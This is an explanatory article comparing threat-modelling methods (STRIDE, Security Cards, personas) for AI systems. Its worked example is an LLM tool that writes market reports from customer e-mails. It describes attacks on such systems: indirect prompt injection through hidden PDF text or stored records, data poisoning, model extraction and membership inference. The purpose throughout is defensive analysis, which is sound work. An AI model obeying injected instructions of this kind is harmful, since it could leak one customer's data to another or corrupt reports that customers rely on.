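# Threat modelling for AI systems: STRIDE, card-based methods and persona-based methods compared

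## What threat modelling asks, and an example system

Threat modelling is the practice of working out what could go wrong with a system, who or what could cause it, and what to do about it, preferably while the design is still easy to change. Security engineers developed it for ordinary software, and teams now apply it to systems that contain machine-learning models. The Threat Modeling Manifesto, a joint statement written in 2020 by a group of practitioners, researchers and authors, reduces the work to four questions under *What is threat modeling?*: what the team is building, what could go wrong with it, how the team will respond, and whether the result is "good enough". The questions come from the security engineer Adam Shostack, whose *Understanding The Four-Question Framework for Threat Modeling* (2024) words the last one more strictly, as "Did we do a good job?"

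Methods differ mostly in how they help people answer the second question. In *Threat Modeling*, written for the Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon University, Shevchenko, Chick and colleagues (2018) reviewed twelve methods and recommended none over the rest. STRIDE, which they considered the most mature, is a fixed list of six threat categories that analysts apply to a diagram of the system. Security Cards is a deck of 42 prompts for discussion. In the persona non grata method, analysts invent an adversary with a motive, goals and skills, and try to imagine how that person would misuse the system.

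### The e-mail reporting system

*Emerging Challenges in Threat Modeling for GenAI-Augmented Systems* (Díaz Ferreyra, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) examines a business-intelligence tool at a small or medium-sized company. The tool reads customers' e-mails and their PDF attachments and writes market reports to fit each customer's requirements. Its four tasks are processing e-mail, generating reports, registering customers and displaying dashboards.

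Language models do part of the work, mainly in the first two tasks. They process incoming messages and attachments, check the e-mails (for duplicates, for instance), prepare internal records such as customer profiles and historical data, and draft the reports. The company accesses these models, which it does not develop itself, through Azure OpenAI, a Microsoft cloud service. It uses other Microsoft products to coordinate the steps, manage customer data and display the results.

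The system has 10 processes, 7 data stores, 27 data flows and 2 external entities. Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues say that 3 of the processes use a language model, but their threat analysis covers 4: PDF processing, validated e-mail processing, customer record pre-processing and customer report generation. Most of the threats below arise because outsiders supply much of what the tool reads and the tool also holds information about other customers.

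### Asset, threat, vulnerability, mitigation, risk

An *asset* is something of value that needs protection. Tufts University's *Overview of Threat Modeling* counts intangible things as well as data and money, so the customer profiles in the reporting tool and customers' trust in the reports are both assets.

A *threat* is a way someone or something could cause the system to do harm or fail to protect an asset. For example, a customer might hide an instruction in a PDF, and the language model might follow it when drafting a report. Most of the definitions under *threat* in the glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) cover any "circumstance or event" with the potential for adverse impact. They don't require an attacker, so a model accidentally putting a wrong sales figure into a report also fits. But Shostack + Associates' *The Ultimate Beginner's Guide to Threat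 Modeling* warns that some security communities use "threat" to mean the attacker, for whom "adversary" is the clearer word.

A *vulnerability* is a weakness that makes a threat possible. The reporting tool has one if it pastes the text of an attachment next to its own instructions and gives the model no reliable way to tell them apart. A *mitigation* makes the threat harder to carry out or limits the damage. The company could have an employee read each report before it goes out, or restrict the report-writing process to the records of the customer in question.

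*Risk* combines how likely a threat is with how much harm it would do; several of the definitions that NIST collects take this form. A hidden instruction that changes the layout of a report may be easy to carry out and nearly harmless. One that copies a competitor's figures into the report could lose the company a customer even if it succeeds only once. A threat-modelling session may record both threats, but ranking them is a separate judgement.

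### The stages of an exercise

The team works through the four questions in order. It first describes the system: its purpose, who interacts with it, what data it handles, which assets matter, and what the team assumes. The team should write its assumptions down so that people can challenge them later. For example, the designers of the e-mail tool might assume, without ever saying so, that all registered customers mean well.

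The team then looks for threats. Tufts University recommends a session of at least two hours, with the first hour for agreeing on how the system works and the second for threats and mitigations. It suggests inviting the engineers who build and test the system, security analysts, people skilled at breaking software, and product owners who can weigh security against business goals. A well-written threat includes the actor, any preconditions, the actor's actions, and the consequences for assets and users. "Prompt injection in PDF processing" would not meet that standard because an engineer could not tell from it who gains what.

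The team then chooses one of four responses to each threat. It can mitigate the threat, for instance by stripping invisible text from PDFs. It can eliminate the threat by removing the feature, so that the tool no longer accepts attachments. It can transfer the threat by making someone else responsible for it, such as a supplier or a customer. Or it can accept the threat if the drawbacks of a remedy would defeat the purpose of the product.

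In the last stage, the team checks whether the diagram matches what the engineers built, whether someone has dealt with each threat, and whether a test would detect each problem if it occurred.

### Data flow diagrams and trust boundaries

Analysts usually describe the system with a data flow diagram, which has four kinds of element. External entities are people or systems outside the one under study, processes act on data, data stores keep it, and data flows are arrows showing where it moves. Analysts often begin with a context diagram, which shows the whole system as a single process with its users around it, and then divide that process into its main parts. Scandariato, Wuyts and Joosen, in *A descriptive study of Microsoft's threat modeling technique*, say this second level of detail is often enough.

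In the e-mail tool, one arrow carries attachments into the PDF processing step, and two others carry the processing status and the attachment's metadata out of it. Further along, the report generation step takes in authorisation data and pre-processed customer records and sends out finished reports. An analyst who follows these arrows can see that outside text and customer records both reach processes that use a language model, and can ask whether the two are ever combined.

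A trust boundary is a line in the diagram where data or requests pass between parts that the designers trust to different degrees. Analysts often draw it as a dashed red line. For example, a trust boundary separates the public internet from a company's private network. At a boundary, the system often has to check who is calling and what they may do, and it may have to treat incoming data as untrusted until it has validated them. In the e-mail tool, one obvious place for a boundary is where customers' messages arrive, and another is where the company's data leave for the outside model service. Validation is harder here than in ordinary software because a well-formed e-mail can still contain a sentence that the model treats as an instruction.

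The diagram also limits the analysis. Shevchenko and colleagues point out that STRIDE's success depends on an accurate diagram, and that a data flow diagram alone cannot represent security-related design decisions. For example, an arrow from a data store to a process does not show whether the data flowing between them are encrypted, unless someone writes that down.

### Where each method starts

STRIDE starts from the diagram. The analyst takes an element, such as the flow of attachments into PDF processing, and considers which of the six categories could apply. Security Cards starts from prompts about people and adversaries: who might attack, why, which assets would interest them, and how they might attack. The persona method starts from one imagined person, such as a market analyst at a rival firm who registers as a customer to find out what other customers are buying, and then turns to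 the parts of the system this person could misuse.

People who compare these methods sometimes say that cards and personas work at a "higher abstraction", which in practice means that participants need to know less about how the system works before contributing. To propose a STRIDE threat to the e-mail tool, someone has to know that a PDF processing step exists and what flows into and out of it. Someone responding to a card about financial well-being only needs to know that the tool writes market reports and that customers act on them. A salesperson who has never seen the diagram may know better than any engineer which customers compete with each other and what a leaked report would be worth.

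The drawback of the lower entry requirement is that people can raise threats without locating them in the system. "A rival could get our customers' figures" is a real concern, but nobody can fix it until someone has traced it to a process, a store or a flow. STRIDE produces threats that already have a location, but its categories offer little help in working out who would want to attack. Tufts University recommends STRIDE to novices, who might otherwise overlook whole categories of threat, and adds that it is no substitute for thinking like an attacker.

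### Attacks on systems that contain models

Six kinds of attack recur in threat models of AI systems. The middle column below simplifies the definitions in NIST's taxonomy, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025). The right-hand column gives invented examples for the e-mail tool.

| Attack | What the attacker does | Example in the e-mail tool |
|---|---|---|
| Data poisoning | Inserts or alters data that a model learns from, in order to change its behaviour. | A customer sends months of false sales figures, which the company later uses to fine-tune a model. |
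| Evasion | Modifies an input so that a trained model gives the wrong result. | A sender rewords an old request just enough for the duplicate check to pass it as new. |
| Model extraction | Queries a model in order to learn its architecture or parameters. | Someone sends thousands of varied requests and uses the reports to build an imitation of the model. |
| Model inversion | Uses a trained model to reconstruct typical features of its training data. | An outsider recovers what a typical customer profile looks like from a model that learned from such profiles. |
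| Membership inference | Determines whether a particular record was in the training data. | A competitor works out that a certain firm's record was in the fine-tuning data, and so that the firm is a customer. |
| Prompt injection | Places text in a language model's input that makes it follow the attacker's instructions. | A PDF contains white text on a white page with orders for the report writer. |

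Prompt injection is direct when the attacker is the user who types the prompt, and indirect when the attacker controls something the model reads, such as a web page or a document. The hidden text in the PDF is an indirect injection. Evasion also works through the input, but it needs no instructions and relies on small changes that cause the model to misjudge that input.

Three of the table's examples assume that the company fine-tunes a model on its own data. A company that only rents a model has no training data of its own for outsiders to poison in the strict sense. Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues therefore use "data poisoning" more broadly, to include putting manipulated data into a workflow that a language model relies on. By that definition, false figures in a customer record count as poisoning even if no model ever learns from them. Analysts using the narrow and broad definitions will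 report different threats for the same arrow, which affects any count of threats.

### How researchers score a method

Scandariato and colleagues, who measured how well student teams applied STRIDE, sorted threats into three groups. Correct threats are those that a team reported and the reviewers accepted. False positives are those that the team reported and the reviewers rejected. Overlooked threats, or false negatives, are real threats that the team did not report. Three measures follow:

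- Productivity = correct threats ÷ hours of work
- Precision = correct threats ÷ (correct threats + false positives)
- Recall = correct threats ÷ (correct threats + overlooked threats)

Other researchers use some or all of the same measures. *A replication of a controlled experiment with two STRIDE variants* (2022) reports precision and productivity. A fourth measure is agreement, the extent to which different teams find the same threats in the same system. The aims of the Software Engineering Institute's hybrid method, hTMM, include agreement, no false positives and no overlooked threats.

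Suppose that two reviewers draw up a reference list of 20 threats to the e-mail tool. A team works for 5 hours and reports 15 threats, 12 of which are on the list. The first row of the table gives the team's scores. In the second row, the reviewers have remembered the company's software suppliers and added 10 threats that the team did not find. In the third row, they have started again from the original list and removed two of the 12 matching threats as unrealistic.

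| Reference list | Correct | False positives | Overlooked | Threats per hour | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original 20 | 12 | 3 | 8 | 2.4 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| 10 added | 12 | 3 | 18 | 2.4 | 0.80 | 0.40 |
| 2 struck out | 10 | 5 | 8 | 2.0 | 0.67 | 0.56 |

The team's report is the same in every row. If a second team also finds 12 of the original 20 threats, but only 6 of the same ones, its recall equals the first team's. The teams, however, agree on only 6 of the 18 distinct threats they found between them, and a company that ran both sessions would have found 18 of the 20. Measuring agreement also depends on a common list, because someone has to decide when two differently worded threats are the same.

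Drawing up the list involves choices that affect recall. Scandariato and colleagues first calculated that an exhaustive analysis of every diagram element would give an average of 214 threats per team. They did not use that number to count overlooked threats, because the teams had followed a shortcut in STRIDE's documentation that lets the analysis of one element stand for others of the same type. The two reviewers instead counted each applicable entry in STRIDE's catalogue for which a team had given no example. That made a list of about 60 threats. One team had 18 correct threats, 3 false positives and 44 overlooked threats, so its precision was 0.86 and its recall 0.29. Against a list of 214, its recall would have been about 0.08.

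The reviewers counted a threat as correct if it was realistic, could occur under the stated security assumptions, and clearly matched an entry in the catalogue. The third condition is reasonable in a study of STRIDE alone, but it would be unfair in a comparison with cards or personas. A realistic threat missing from the catalogue would count as a false positive, and finding such threats is a major reason to use those methods.

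For the e-mail tool, Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues used the Top 10 for LLM Applications from OWASP, a foundation that publishes guidance on software security. This list was not part of any of the methods they tried. They recorded which of its ten categories each method's threats fell into. They acknowledge that this matching took judgement, and they made no match where the correspondence was unclear.

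## STRIDE and the experiments that measured it

STRIDE began as a memo, *The threats to our products*, in which Kohnfelder and Garg (1999) recommended that every Microsoft product team use six categories of threat to examine its product during design. The memo appeared in an internal Microsoft journal and, as Shostack recalls in *20 Years of STRIDE*, did not become public for more than a decade. Kohnfelder and Garg described each category, gave examples, and named the types of product it applied to. They thought, for instance, that elevation of privilege did not apply to desktop applications, which let the operating system handle privileges. The memo contained no procedure for working through a diagram.

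Each category is the violation of a property that a secure system should have. *Uncover Security Design Flaws Using The STRIDE Approach*, which Hernan, Lambert and colleagues wrote for Microsoft, pairs the categories with the properties as follows.

| Category | What the attacker does | Property violated |
|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | Passes for another user or program | Authentication |
| Tampering | Changes data or other resources without permission | Integrity |
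| Repudiation | Does something and can plausibly deny it later | Non-repudiation |
| Information disclosure | Obtains information that he or she is not supposed to see | Confidentiality |
| Denial of service | Makes the system or part of it unavailable to its users | Availability |
| Elevation of privilege | Gains access beyond what the system should allow | Authorisation |

The team can use the property to choose a mitigation. If an outsider could read the e-mail tool's reports on their way to customers, the threat is to confidentiality, and encryption is an obvious candidate.

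### From categories to a procedure

Microsoft later tied the categories to the data flow diagram. Microsoft's *stride chart* (2007) presents a chart that the company used to teach developers, testers and programme managers how to get from a diagram to a set of threats. Many of them had some exposure to security but did not know its vocabulary. The chart assigns categories to each type of element:

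| Element | S | T | R | I | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| External entity | ✓ | | ✓ | | | |
| Process | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ |
| Data store | | ✓ | | ✓ | ✓ | |
| Data flow | | ✓ | | ✓ | ✓ | |

Not every STRIDE threat applies to every element, which saves the team work. A customer is outside the system, so the team cannot protect the customer's computer, but it needs to know whether the customer is genuine and whether they could later deny sending something. A data flow has no identity or privileges, but someone could alter, read or block it.

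In STRIDE-per-element, the analyst checks each element for concrete threats in every category the chart assigns to it. A published catalogue of 12 "threat trees" helps with this step. Each tree starts from a general threat, such as tampering with a data flow, and branches into more specific ways of carrying it out.

Hernan and colleagues show why such a catalogue is useful with the example of an imaginary company whose sales staff send in files for a weekly report. They first think of threats unaided, then turn to the tree for tampering with a data flow, which includes the question of whether the flow has any defence against replayed messages. If it has none, a salesperson competing for a holiday could submit the same genuine sales figures twice. The attack is simple, but they had overlooked it until they reached that question. The team next needs to find out whether the design already prevents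 it.

In STRIDE-per-interaction, the analyst uses a larger chart to examine each interaction rather than each element. An interaction consists of an origin, a destination and whatever passes between them. Christl and Tarrach (2021), in *The analysis approach of ThreatGet*, quote Shostack's argument in his textbook that threats "don't show up in a vacuum" and appear in the interactions of a system. In the same book, he recommends the per-element variant to beginners and calls the per-interaction variant too complex to use without a reference chart. According to Christl and Tarrach, Microsoft's own threat-modelling tool mainly follows the per-interaction variant.

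### One path through the e-mail tool

The following example uses invented threats to show how STRIDE-per-element applies to part of the e-mail reporting system, from a customer's attachment, through PDF processing, to the finished report. It assumes that the company saves the details extracted from each PDF in a store of customer records, and it treats the pre-processing of those records as part of report generation.

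| Element | Threats |
|---|---|
| Customer (external entity) | S: A rival writes from an address that resembles a registered customer's. R: A customer sends false sales figures and later denies it. |
| Attachments (flow) | T: Someone alters a PDF on its way to the company. I: Someone intercepts and reads it. D: Someone floods the mailbox so that genuine attachments bounce. |
| PDF processing (process) | S: A rogue program poses as this step and collects attachments. T: Hidden text changes the details that the model extracts. R: The step keeps no log, so nobody can show which file a figure came from. I: An error message quotes another customer's PDF. D: An enormous PDF ties up the model. E: Hidden text makes the model use a function that customers have no right to use. |
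| Extracted details (flow) | T: An insider alters the details before they reach the store. I: An insider copies them. D: An insider cuts the connection. |
| Customer records (store) | T: An intruder edits a competitor's record. I: An employee reads records that he does not need for his job. D: Someone fills the store with junk until it accepts nothing more. |
| Retrieved records (flow) | T: An insider swaps one customer's records for another's. I: An insider copies them. D: An insider blocks them, and reports come out empty. |
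| Report generation (process) | S: A rogue program poses as this step and requests records. T: An instruction saved in a record changes the report's conclusions. R: Nobody can show which prompt produced a disputed report. I: A report includes a competitor's figures. D: Someone requests thousands of reports and uses up the company's model quota. E: An instruction saved in a record makes the step fetch data that the customer may not see. |
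| Customer reports (flow) | T: Someone alters a report before it arrives. I: Someone intercepts and reads it. D: Someone gets the company's address blocked as spam. |

These 8 elements give 29 element-category pairs, with one threat for each. Several of these threats are the same attack. Text hidden in a PDF is listed under both tampering and elevation of privilege at the PDF processing step and again at the report step, and it could also cause a competitor's figures to leak. Hernan and colleagues welcome some redundancy and advise analysts not to worry much about which category a threat belongs in.

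The number of pairs for any diagram follows from the chart:

pairs = 6 × processes + 3 × (data stores + data flows) + 2 × external entities

The element counts that Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues give for the whole e-mail tool produce 6 × 10 + 3 × (7 + 27) + 2 × 2 = 166 pairs. At ten minutes a pair, the team would need nearly 28 hours, whereas Tufts University recommends a minimum of two hours for a session. Each new process with one flow in and one flow out adds another 12 pairs. Tampering, information disclosure and denial of service account for 132 of the 166 pairs because they apply to every store and flow as well as every process.

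A pair can also contain more than one threat. In the student experiment described below, the average diagram had about 47 pairs by the same formula, and the researchers counted an average of 214 applicable threats, or roughly 4.6 per pair. At that rate, the e-mail tool would have about 760 threats. This extrapolation is crude because the students' system had no security controls, so more of the catalogue applied to it.

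Analysts can shorten the list by letting one element stand for others of its type, or by merging similar elements that use the same technology and sit inside the same trust boundary. They can also focus on the most exposed parts of the system. Hernan and colleagues would examine a flow from the internet more closely than one between two internal components, but they would not ignore the internal one, because the team may have drawn the boundary in the wrong place. All of these shortcuts depend on judgement, which the chart was supposed to make less necessary.

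### What 57 students found and overlooked

Scandariato and colleagues set out to measure STRIDE because, as far as they knew, nobody had. Their participants were 57 final-year master's students in computer science, from three successive years of a course. The students analysed a system for a newspaper publisher to produce and sell digital editions. They received the catalogue of threat trees and about 50 pages of documentation, including 30 use cases.

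The teams, most of which had four members, had three lectures and a four-hour laboratory session, then about ten days to finish at home. Most teams analysed only part of the system, such as the part that journalists and managers use. In the first two years, the teams had to assume that the system had no authentication, logging or encryption. They wrote up each threat as a misuse case.

Two of the researchers independently marked the reports from the first two years. They disagreed on less than 4% of the 260 reported threats and settled those cases by discussion. In the third year, when the system had controls for authentication and authorisation, only one of them marked the reports.

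| | First two years | Third year |
|---|---|---|
| Students | 41 in 10 teams | 16 in 4 teams |
| Average number of diagram elements | 14.3 | 47.25 |
| Average hours per team | 25.1 | 73.75 |
| Valid threats per hour | 1.8 | 0.5 |
| Precision | 0.81 | 0.76 |
| Recall | 0.36 | 0.31 |

In the first two years, the average team reported 21.1 correct threats and 4.9 false positives, and overlooked 38.7 threats. Hours are the combined total for all team members. The rate of 1.8 threats per hour excludes time spent writing misuse cases. Including that time lowers the rate to 0.9.

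Teams varied widely around these averages. One team found 53 threats and overlooked 2, a recall of 0.96, while another found 8 and overlooked 52, a recall of 0.13. The median recall, calculated from the published counts, is about 0.26, so a typical team found roughly a quarter of the threats on the reviewers' list. Teams that worked longer did not find more, although ten teams are too few to rule out a connection.

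In the repudiation category, teams reported about as many false threats as correct ones, often because they described a threat too vaguely for anyone to judge whether it was realistic. In denial of service, they overlooked almost three times as many threats as they found. Scandariato and colleagues saw no particular threat that teams kept forgetting. They had the impression that the number of possibilities overwhelmed the students, since the tree for denial of service alone has 20 endpoints.

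The students rated drawing the diagram and assigning categories as easy, and the other steps as of normal difficulty. They seemed unaware of how much they had overlooked. Teams that rated the search for threats as harder tended to find more of them, which may mean that they better understood what the search involved.

The third year gave some evidence of a benefit that these scores do not capture. Before using STRIDE, the students were explicitly told to write security requirements for authentication and authorisation, but every team neglected authentication. After the analysis, teams required hard-to-guess passwords, sessions that expire, and ways for customers to check that they were dealing with the real system. But there was no comparison group, and people often improve on a second attempt at the same problem.

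### The experiment on the two variants

If threats appear in interactions, analysts who examine interactions might find more of them. Katja Tuma and Riccardo Scandariato tested this in *Two architectural threat analysis techniques compared* (2018), an experiment with 110 students in teams of three to five. Some teams used STRIDE-per-element and others STRIDE-per-interaction. They analysed a home monitoring system in which sensors send readings through a gateway to an online service, which alerts the owner to events such as smoke.

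Winnie Mbaka and Tuma repeated the experiment with 45 students in *A replication of a controlled experiment with two STRIDE variants*. They assigned students to the variants at random, and almost all the students worked in pairs. The students watched training videos beforehand, then drew a diagram and listed threats during a two-hour class. Twelve teams used the per-element variant and ten used the other. The table gives the per-team averages that Mbaka and Tuma report for both experiments.

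| | 2018, per element | 2018, per interaction | Replication, per element | Replication, per interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct threats | 14.3 | 11.6 | 5.33 | 5.90 |
| False positives | 14.2 | 15 | 11.25 | 9.50 |
| Hours | 3.5 | 3.95 | 2.27 | 1.91 |
| Correct threats per hour | 4.35 | 3.27 | 2.5 | 3.57 |
| Precision | 0.62 | 0.58 | 0.40 | 0.43 |

The per-element teams did slightly better in 2018 and the per-interaction teams in the replication, but the differences in productivity and precision were not statistically significant in either experiment. Much of the productivity gap in the replication comes from one per-interaction pair, who found 10 correct threats in 55 minutes. Without them, the per-interaction average would be about 2.8 threats per hour.

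Finding no significant difference does not show that the variants perform equally well, so Mbaka and Tuma also ran an equivalence test to check whether any difference was small enough to ignore. They set the limits at half a threat per hour for productivity and 5% for precision. The data did not establish equivalence on either measure. Mbaka and Tuma conclude that the groups were not equivalent, but a failed equivalence test leaves open whether they were. They also say their results negate the claim that STRIDE-per-interaction suits experts better, which is too strong a conclusion when the difference could easily be due to chance.

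It is unclear whether the variant affected recall. Mbaka and Tuma did not measure recall, but they say that the 2018 experiment found a significant difference in it. *Finding Security Threats That Matter* (2019), an early version of a later study that Tuma led, says that the experiment found no significant difference in precision, recall or productivity. Tuma worked on all three papers, but the two summaries contradict each other, so at least one must be wrong.

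The replication's low precision partly reflects how well students filled in a form, so its 0.40 is not comparable with the 0.81 that Scandariato and colleagues reported. Mbaka and Tuma counted a threat as a false positive if the students left out its description or the assumption behind it, even when the element and category were right. One pair accounted for 63 of the 135 false positives in the per-element group. The hourly figures are not comparable between the two studies either, because the replication timed each pair by the clock and the earlier study added up the hours of every team member.

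The experiments give teams little reason to prefer one variant over the other. Students in the replication found both tedious, though they liked the per-interaction variant somewhat more.

### Systematic and complete

People who recommend STRIDE often describe it as systematic, and some claim that it is complete in some sense. In February 2006, an anonymous commenter on Microsoft's *why threat model* wrote that "all the threats we've ever found" fall into the six categories. In *TRACE*, Beyer (2026) credits STRIDE with complete coverage of conventional components, even though he proposes his own method to make up for its weaknesses. "Complete" might mean that every threat fits one of the categories, that the team has checked every element, or that the team has found every threat.

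The commenter's claim about the categories is weaker than it sounds, because people who search with six categories will mostly write down threats that fit them. Kohnfelder and Garg themselves listed further threats that software could not fully address, including administrators who turn against their employer and trusted suppliers whose products violate users' privacy. Beyer makes a similar objection about people who do harm while staying within their permissions. For example, an employee of the reporting company who is allowed to read every customer record could sell them all. An analyst who has already thought of this threat can file it under information disclosure, but asking "can someone see data without permission?" would not help the analyst find it, because the employee has permission.

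The categories also cover accidents, though their names suggest deliberate attacks. Kohnfelder and Garg defined a threat as any potential occurrence, "malicious or otherwise", and their examples of tampering include data corrupted by faulty code. So if a language model accidentally writes a wrong sales figure, that counts as tampering, though an analyst looking for attackers could easily leave it out. Later researchers adapted STRIDE to machine learning partly to make such cases explicit.

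A team with enough time can check every element in the diagram, but the check doesn't cover anything the diagram leaves out. In Hernan and colleagues' first diagram for an imaginary company, data goes into a database and nobody reads it. The diagram left out readers because the customer had not mentioned any, so an analyst following it would have found no threats involving them.

Hernan and colleagues also concede that securing a system's parts does not prove that the whole system is secure. Components that resist spoofing individually may become vulnerable to it when connected, often because the connection breaks an assumption that one component's designers made. The hidden instruction in the e-mail tool is an example. The record store can safely save a sentence from a PDF, and the report step can safely read records that contain only data. The danger arises when the report step reads a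 record containing that sentence. STRIDE-per-interaction comes closer to finding this danger because it examines the store and the report step together, but the attacker is still two interactions away. Tuma and Scandariato speculated that following a scenario from end to end might improve the results.

The students' recall of 0.36 is evidence against any claim that STRIDE finds every threat. The reviewers drew their list from STRIDE's catalogue, which the teams had in print, so the score measures how thoroughly the teams worked through it. Threats missing from the catalogue could not count as overlooked, so recall against all realistic threats could have been even lower.

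### Trained analysts

Trained analysts might overlook much less than these students did. Scandariato and colleagues accept that using students limits how far the results apply. The students did not know the publisher's business, and few had practical experience of security.

But Microsoft designed the method for people much like the students. *Experiences Threat Modeling At Microsoft* (Shostack, 2008) describes STRIDE-per-element as practical and "usable by non-experts". Scandariato and colleagues cite a report that most practitioners at Microsoft had at most two hours of training in threat modelling, which is less than the students received. If STRIDE only works well for security specialists, the case for giving ordinary developers a chart is much weaker.

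The closest thing to a test with professionals comes from the car industry. In the later version of *Finding security threats that matter*, Tuma, Sandberg and colleagues compared STRIDE with eSTRIDE, a variant in which analysts first identify the important assets and then follow scenarios through the diagram. They observed 15 participants at two automotive organisations, each with one team per method. Both groups of teams found the same number of threats in a given time, but the eSTRIDE teams found twice as many high-priority ones. Security expertise affected the quality of the results only slightly.

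That last finding is only weak evidence against the reply about novices, since there were only four teams. The comparison between methods is also weaker because Tuma was testing a method, eSTRIDE, that she had helped to develop. Her doctoral thesis, *Efficiency and Automation in Threat Analysis of Software Systems* (2021), lists the eSTRIDE procedure among her contributions to the study. The study's four research questions covered productivity, high-priority threats, how teams spent their time, and expertise, but not how many threats the teams overlooked.

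Experts may search for threats differently from non-experts. Tuma and Mbaka (2022), in *Human Aspect of Threat Analysis*, say that in earlier studies experts spread their attention more evenly over the six categories, while non-experts reported many tampering, information disclosure and denial-of-service threats. These three categories dominate the chart, so non-experts may be following it more literally. Tuma and Mbaka also describe a study in which 25 practitioners achieved very high accuracy, but with a different method, which starts from risk.

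Other evidence from professionals consists of experience and opinion. In Microsoft's *threat modeling from the front lines* (2012), a consultant who had spent about nine months building threat models with customers says that every engagement uncovered insecure design. Hernan and colleagues say that teams at Microsoft nearly always found a design problem that might otherwise have been noticed much later. *Usefulness of data flow diagrams and large language models* (2024) reports agreement among practitioners that threat analysis leads to more secure products. STRIDE is therefore probably worth the effort for many teams, though a session that uncovers one serious flaw can still miss others.

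Microsoft had published no figures on STRIDE's effectiveness when Scandariato and colleagues did their work, and *Finding Security Threats That Matter* still reported none for the per-element variant in 2019. A fair test of the reply about novices would give students and experienced analysts the same diagram and reference list, then count what each group overlooked. Mbaka and Tuma list comparing experts with non-experts as future work.

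## STRIDE adapted to machine learning, generative models and agents

In November 2019, Microsoft published *Threat Modeling AI/ML Systems and Dependencies*, guidance on threats to systems that use machine learning. Marshall, Parikh and colleagues (2019) wrote it so that security engineers and data scientists, who typically have different skills, could discuss attacks on models without having to learn each other's professions.

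Microsoft's "Threat Modeling AI/ML Systems and Dependencies" advised teams to assume that their training data was already poisoned and its supplier compromised. It called data poisoning the greatest security threat in machine learning at the time, because teams had no standard way to detect it and often trained on unchecked public data. Its review questions include whether the team would notice poisoned data, trains on material that users supply, and could return to an earlier version of the model.

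The guidance also covers eleven attacks, some in several variants, and compares each with attacks that security engineers already know. The table shows some of these "traditional parallels".

| Attack on a model | Traditional parallel |
|---|---|
| Targeted misclassification: the attacker perturbs an input to get a chosen answer | Remote elevation of privilege |
| Random misclassification: any wrong answer will do | Temporary denial of service |
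| Indiscriminate data poisoning | Denial of service by an authenticated user |
| Model inversion | Targeted, covert information disclosure |
| Model stealing | Read-only tampering or information disclosure, with a question mark |
| Membership inference | A breach of privacy, which Microsoft did not treat as a security issue |

Even with these parallels, some attacks fit more than one STRIDE category. Marshall and colleagues described perturbation as a breach of input integrity, which would make it tampering, and said it need not result in elevation of privilege. A few lines later, they compared targeted misclassification to remote elevation of privilege because the attacker now controls the model. Both descriptions are reasonable, since integrity concerns how the attack gets in and privilege concerns what the attacker gains. Prompt injection is also hard to assign to a single category.

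In *Threat Modeling Thursday* (2020), on the Shostack + Friends Blog, Shostack welcomed the guidance but questioned parts of it. He discussed an example from a companion document, in which adding noise to an X-ray image changes the model's prediction from normal to abnormal. According to that document, the attacker needs no special privileges. Shostack sketched the system and pointed out that the attacker would need permission to write the altered file back to the store of clinical images.

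He therefore saw the attack as a form of tampering, but he would not expect analysts using STRIDE to discover perturbation attacks "without special training". These views are compatible because STRIDE prompts an analyst to ask whether someone could alter the image, but an analyst who has never heard of perturbation will probably think of someone swapping two patients' scans, and will not plan for noise that changes the model's answer.

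Shostack also worried that so many review questions would encourage teams to leave threat modelling until just before launch. He reworded several questions, such as "Will you be training from user-supplied inputs?", for use at the start of a project. He was surprised to find very little about bias. He left open whether to treat the new attacks as subsets of STRIDE or list them separately, and later researchers have tried both.

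### Mauri and Damiani's STRIDE-AI

*STRIDE-AI* (2021), by Mauri and Damiani, kept STRIDE's six categories but changed how analysts reach them. It focused on data, and *Modeling Threats to AI-ML Systems Using STRIDE* (2022) extended the method to models and to artefacts such as hardware designs.

The analyst first lists the assets involved at each stage of a model's life (requirements, data management, training, tuning, deployment and maintenance). These assets fall into six groups: data, models, actors, processes, tools and artefacts.

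The team then carries out a failure mode and effects analysis, a technique that began in the military and spread to aerospace and other manufacturing. The people responsible for an asset list its functions. Others record what each function depends on, how the asset could fail to perform it, and the causes or effects of each failure. Mauri and Damiani suggest questions to ask at this step, including what the asset must not do, what has gone wrong with it before, and what a customer would notice if it failed. A security analyst then maps the failures to threats.

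Developers use validation data to check a model during training. They may stop training when the model's error on these data rises too much, since that suggests the model is memorising its training examples. An attacker who alters even one item may cause a false rise in the error and end training early. Mauri and Damiani class this failure as a loss of integrity and availability, which correspond to tampering and denial of service.

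To make this mapping possible, they redefined the six security properties for machine learning:

| Property | Definition for machine learning | STRIDE threat |
|---|---|---|
| Authenticity | The model verifiably generated the output. | Spoofing |
| Integrity | Unauthorised third parties cannot change or add to information in the model's life cycle. | Tampering |
| Non-repudiation | Nobody can deny that the model generated its output. | Repudiation |
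| Confidentiality | Using the model reveals only its input and output. | Information disclosure |
| Availability | The model computes useful outputs, clearly different from random noise. | Denial of service |
| Authorisation | Only authorised parties can submit inputs and receive the outputs. | Elevation of privilege |

The definition of availability differs most from ordinary usage. Under this definition, a model that promptly answers every request with nonsense is unavailable, so an attacker can cause a denial of service by adding enough random examples to its training data.

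Mauri and Damiani define the confidentiality of training data more formally. Suppose one model is trained on a data set and another on the same set with one record, *e*, replaced by a random record, *r*. The training set is confidential if an observer can infer the same information about *e* from either model, whichever record *e* is. A nearest-neighbour model fails this test because it looks up the closest training example, so anyone who deploys the model hands over the training data with it.

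Finally, the analyst looks up each asset in tables that list its properties, the matching threats and known attacks. These tables have gaps. The row for labelled training data lists only authenticity and integrity, even though it describes an attack that "target[s] availability". The rows for training, validation and augmented data omit confidentiality, although Mauri and Damiani define that property for all three. The row for raw data omits integrity but describes attackers who stealthily modify such data. A team that relied on the tables alone would not consider these combinations of asset and property. For deployed models, the tables list all six threats, so they don't narrow the search.

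### The solar-power case

Mauri and Damiani applied the method to a system that predicts hardware failures for a European renewable-energy company. Sensors at power stations send readings to data loggers, which sign them and forward them to the company's platform. The company prepares the data and passes them to a separate platform, TOREADOR, where a model learns from them and later makes predictions. Employees see the predictions on a dashboard and decide what maintenance to do.

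The tables list spoofing and tampering as threats to the stream of training data. Mauri and Damiani's threat tree for tampering has two main branches, in which an attacker either inserts false readings or changes the labels on genuine ones. They removed the first branch because the loggers sign every reading, but the signatures don't protect the labels, which the company's platform adds afterwards. An analyst who knew only that the data was signed could easily have judged the whole stream safe.

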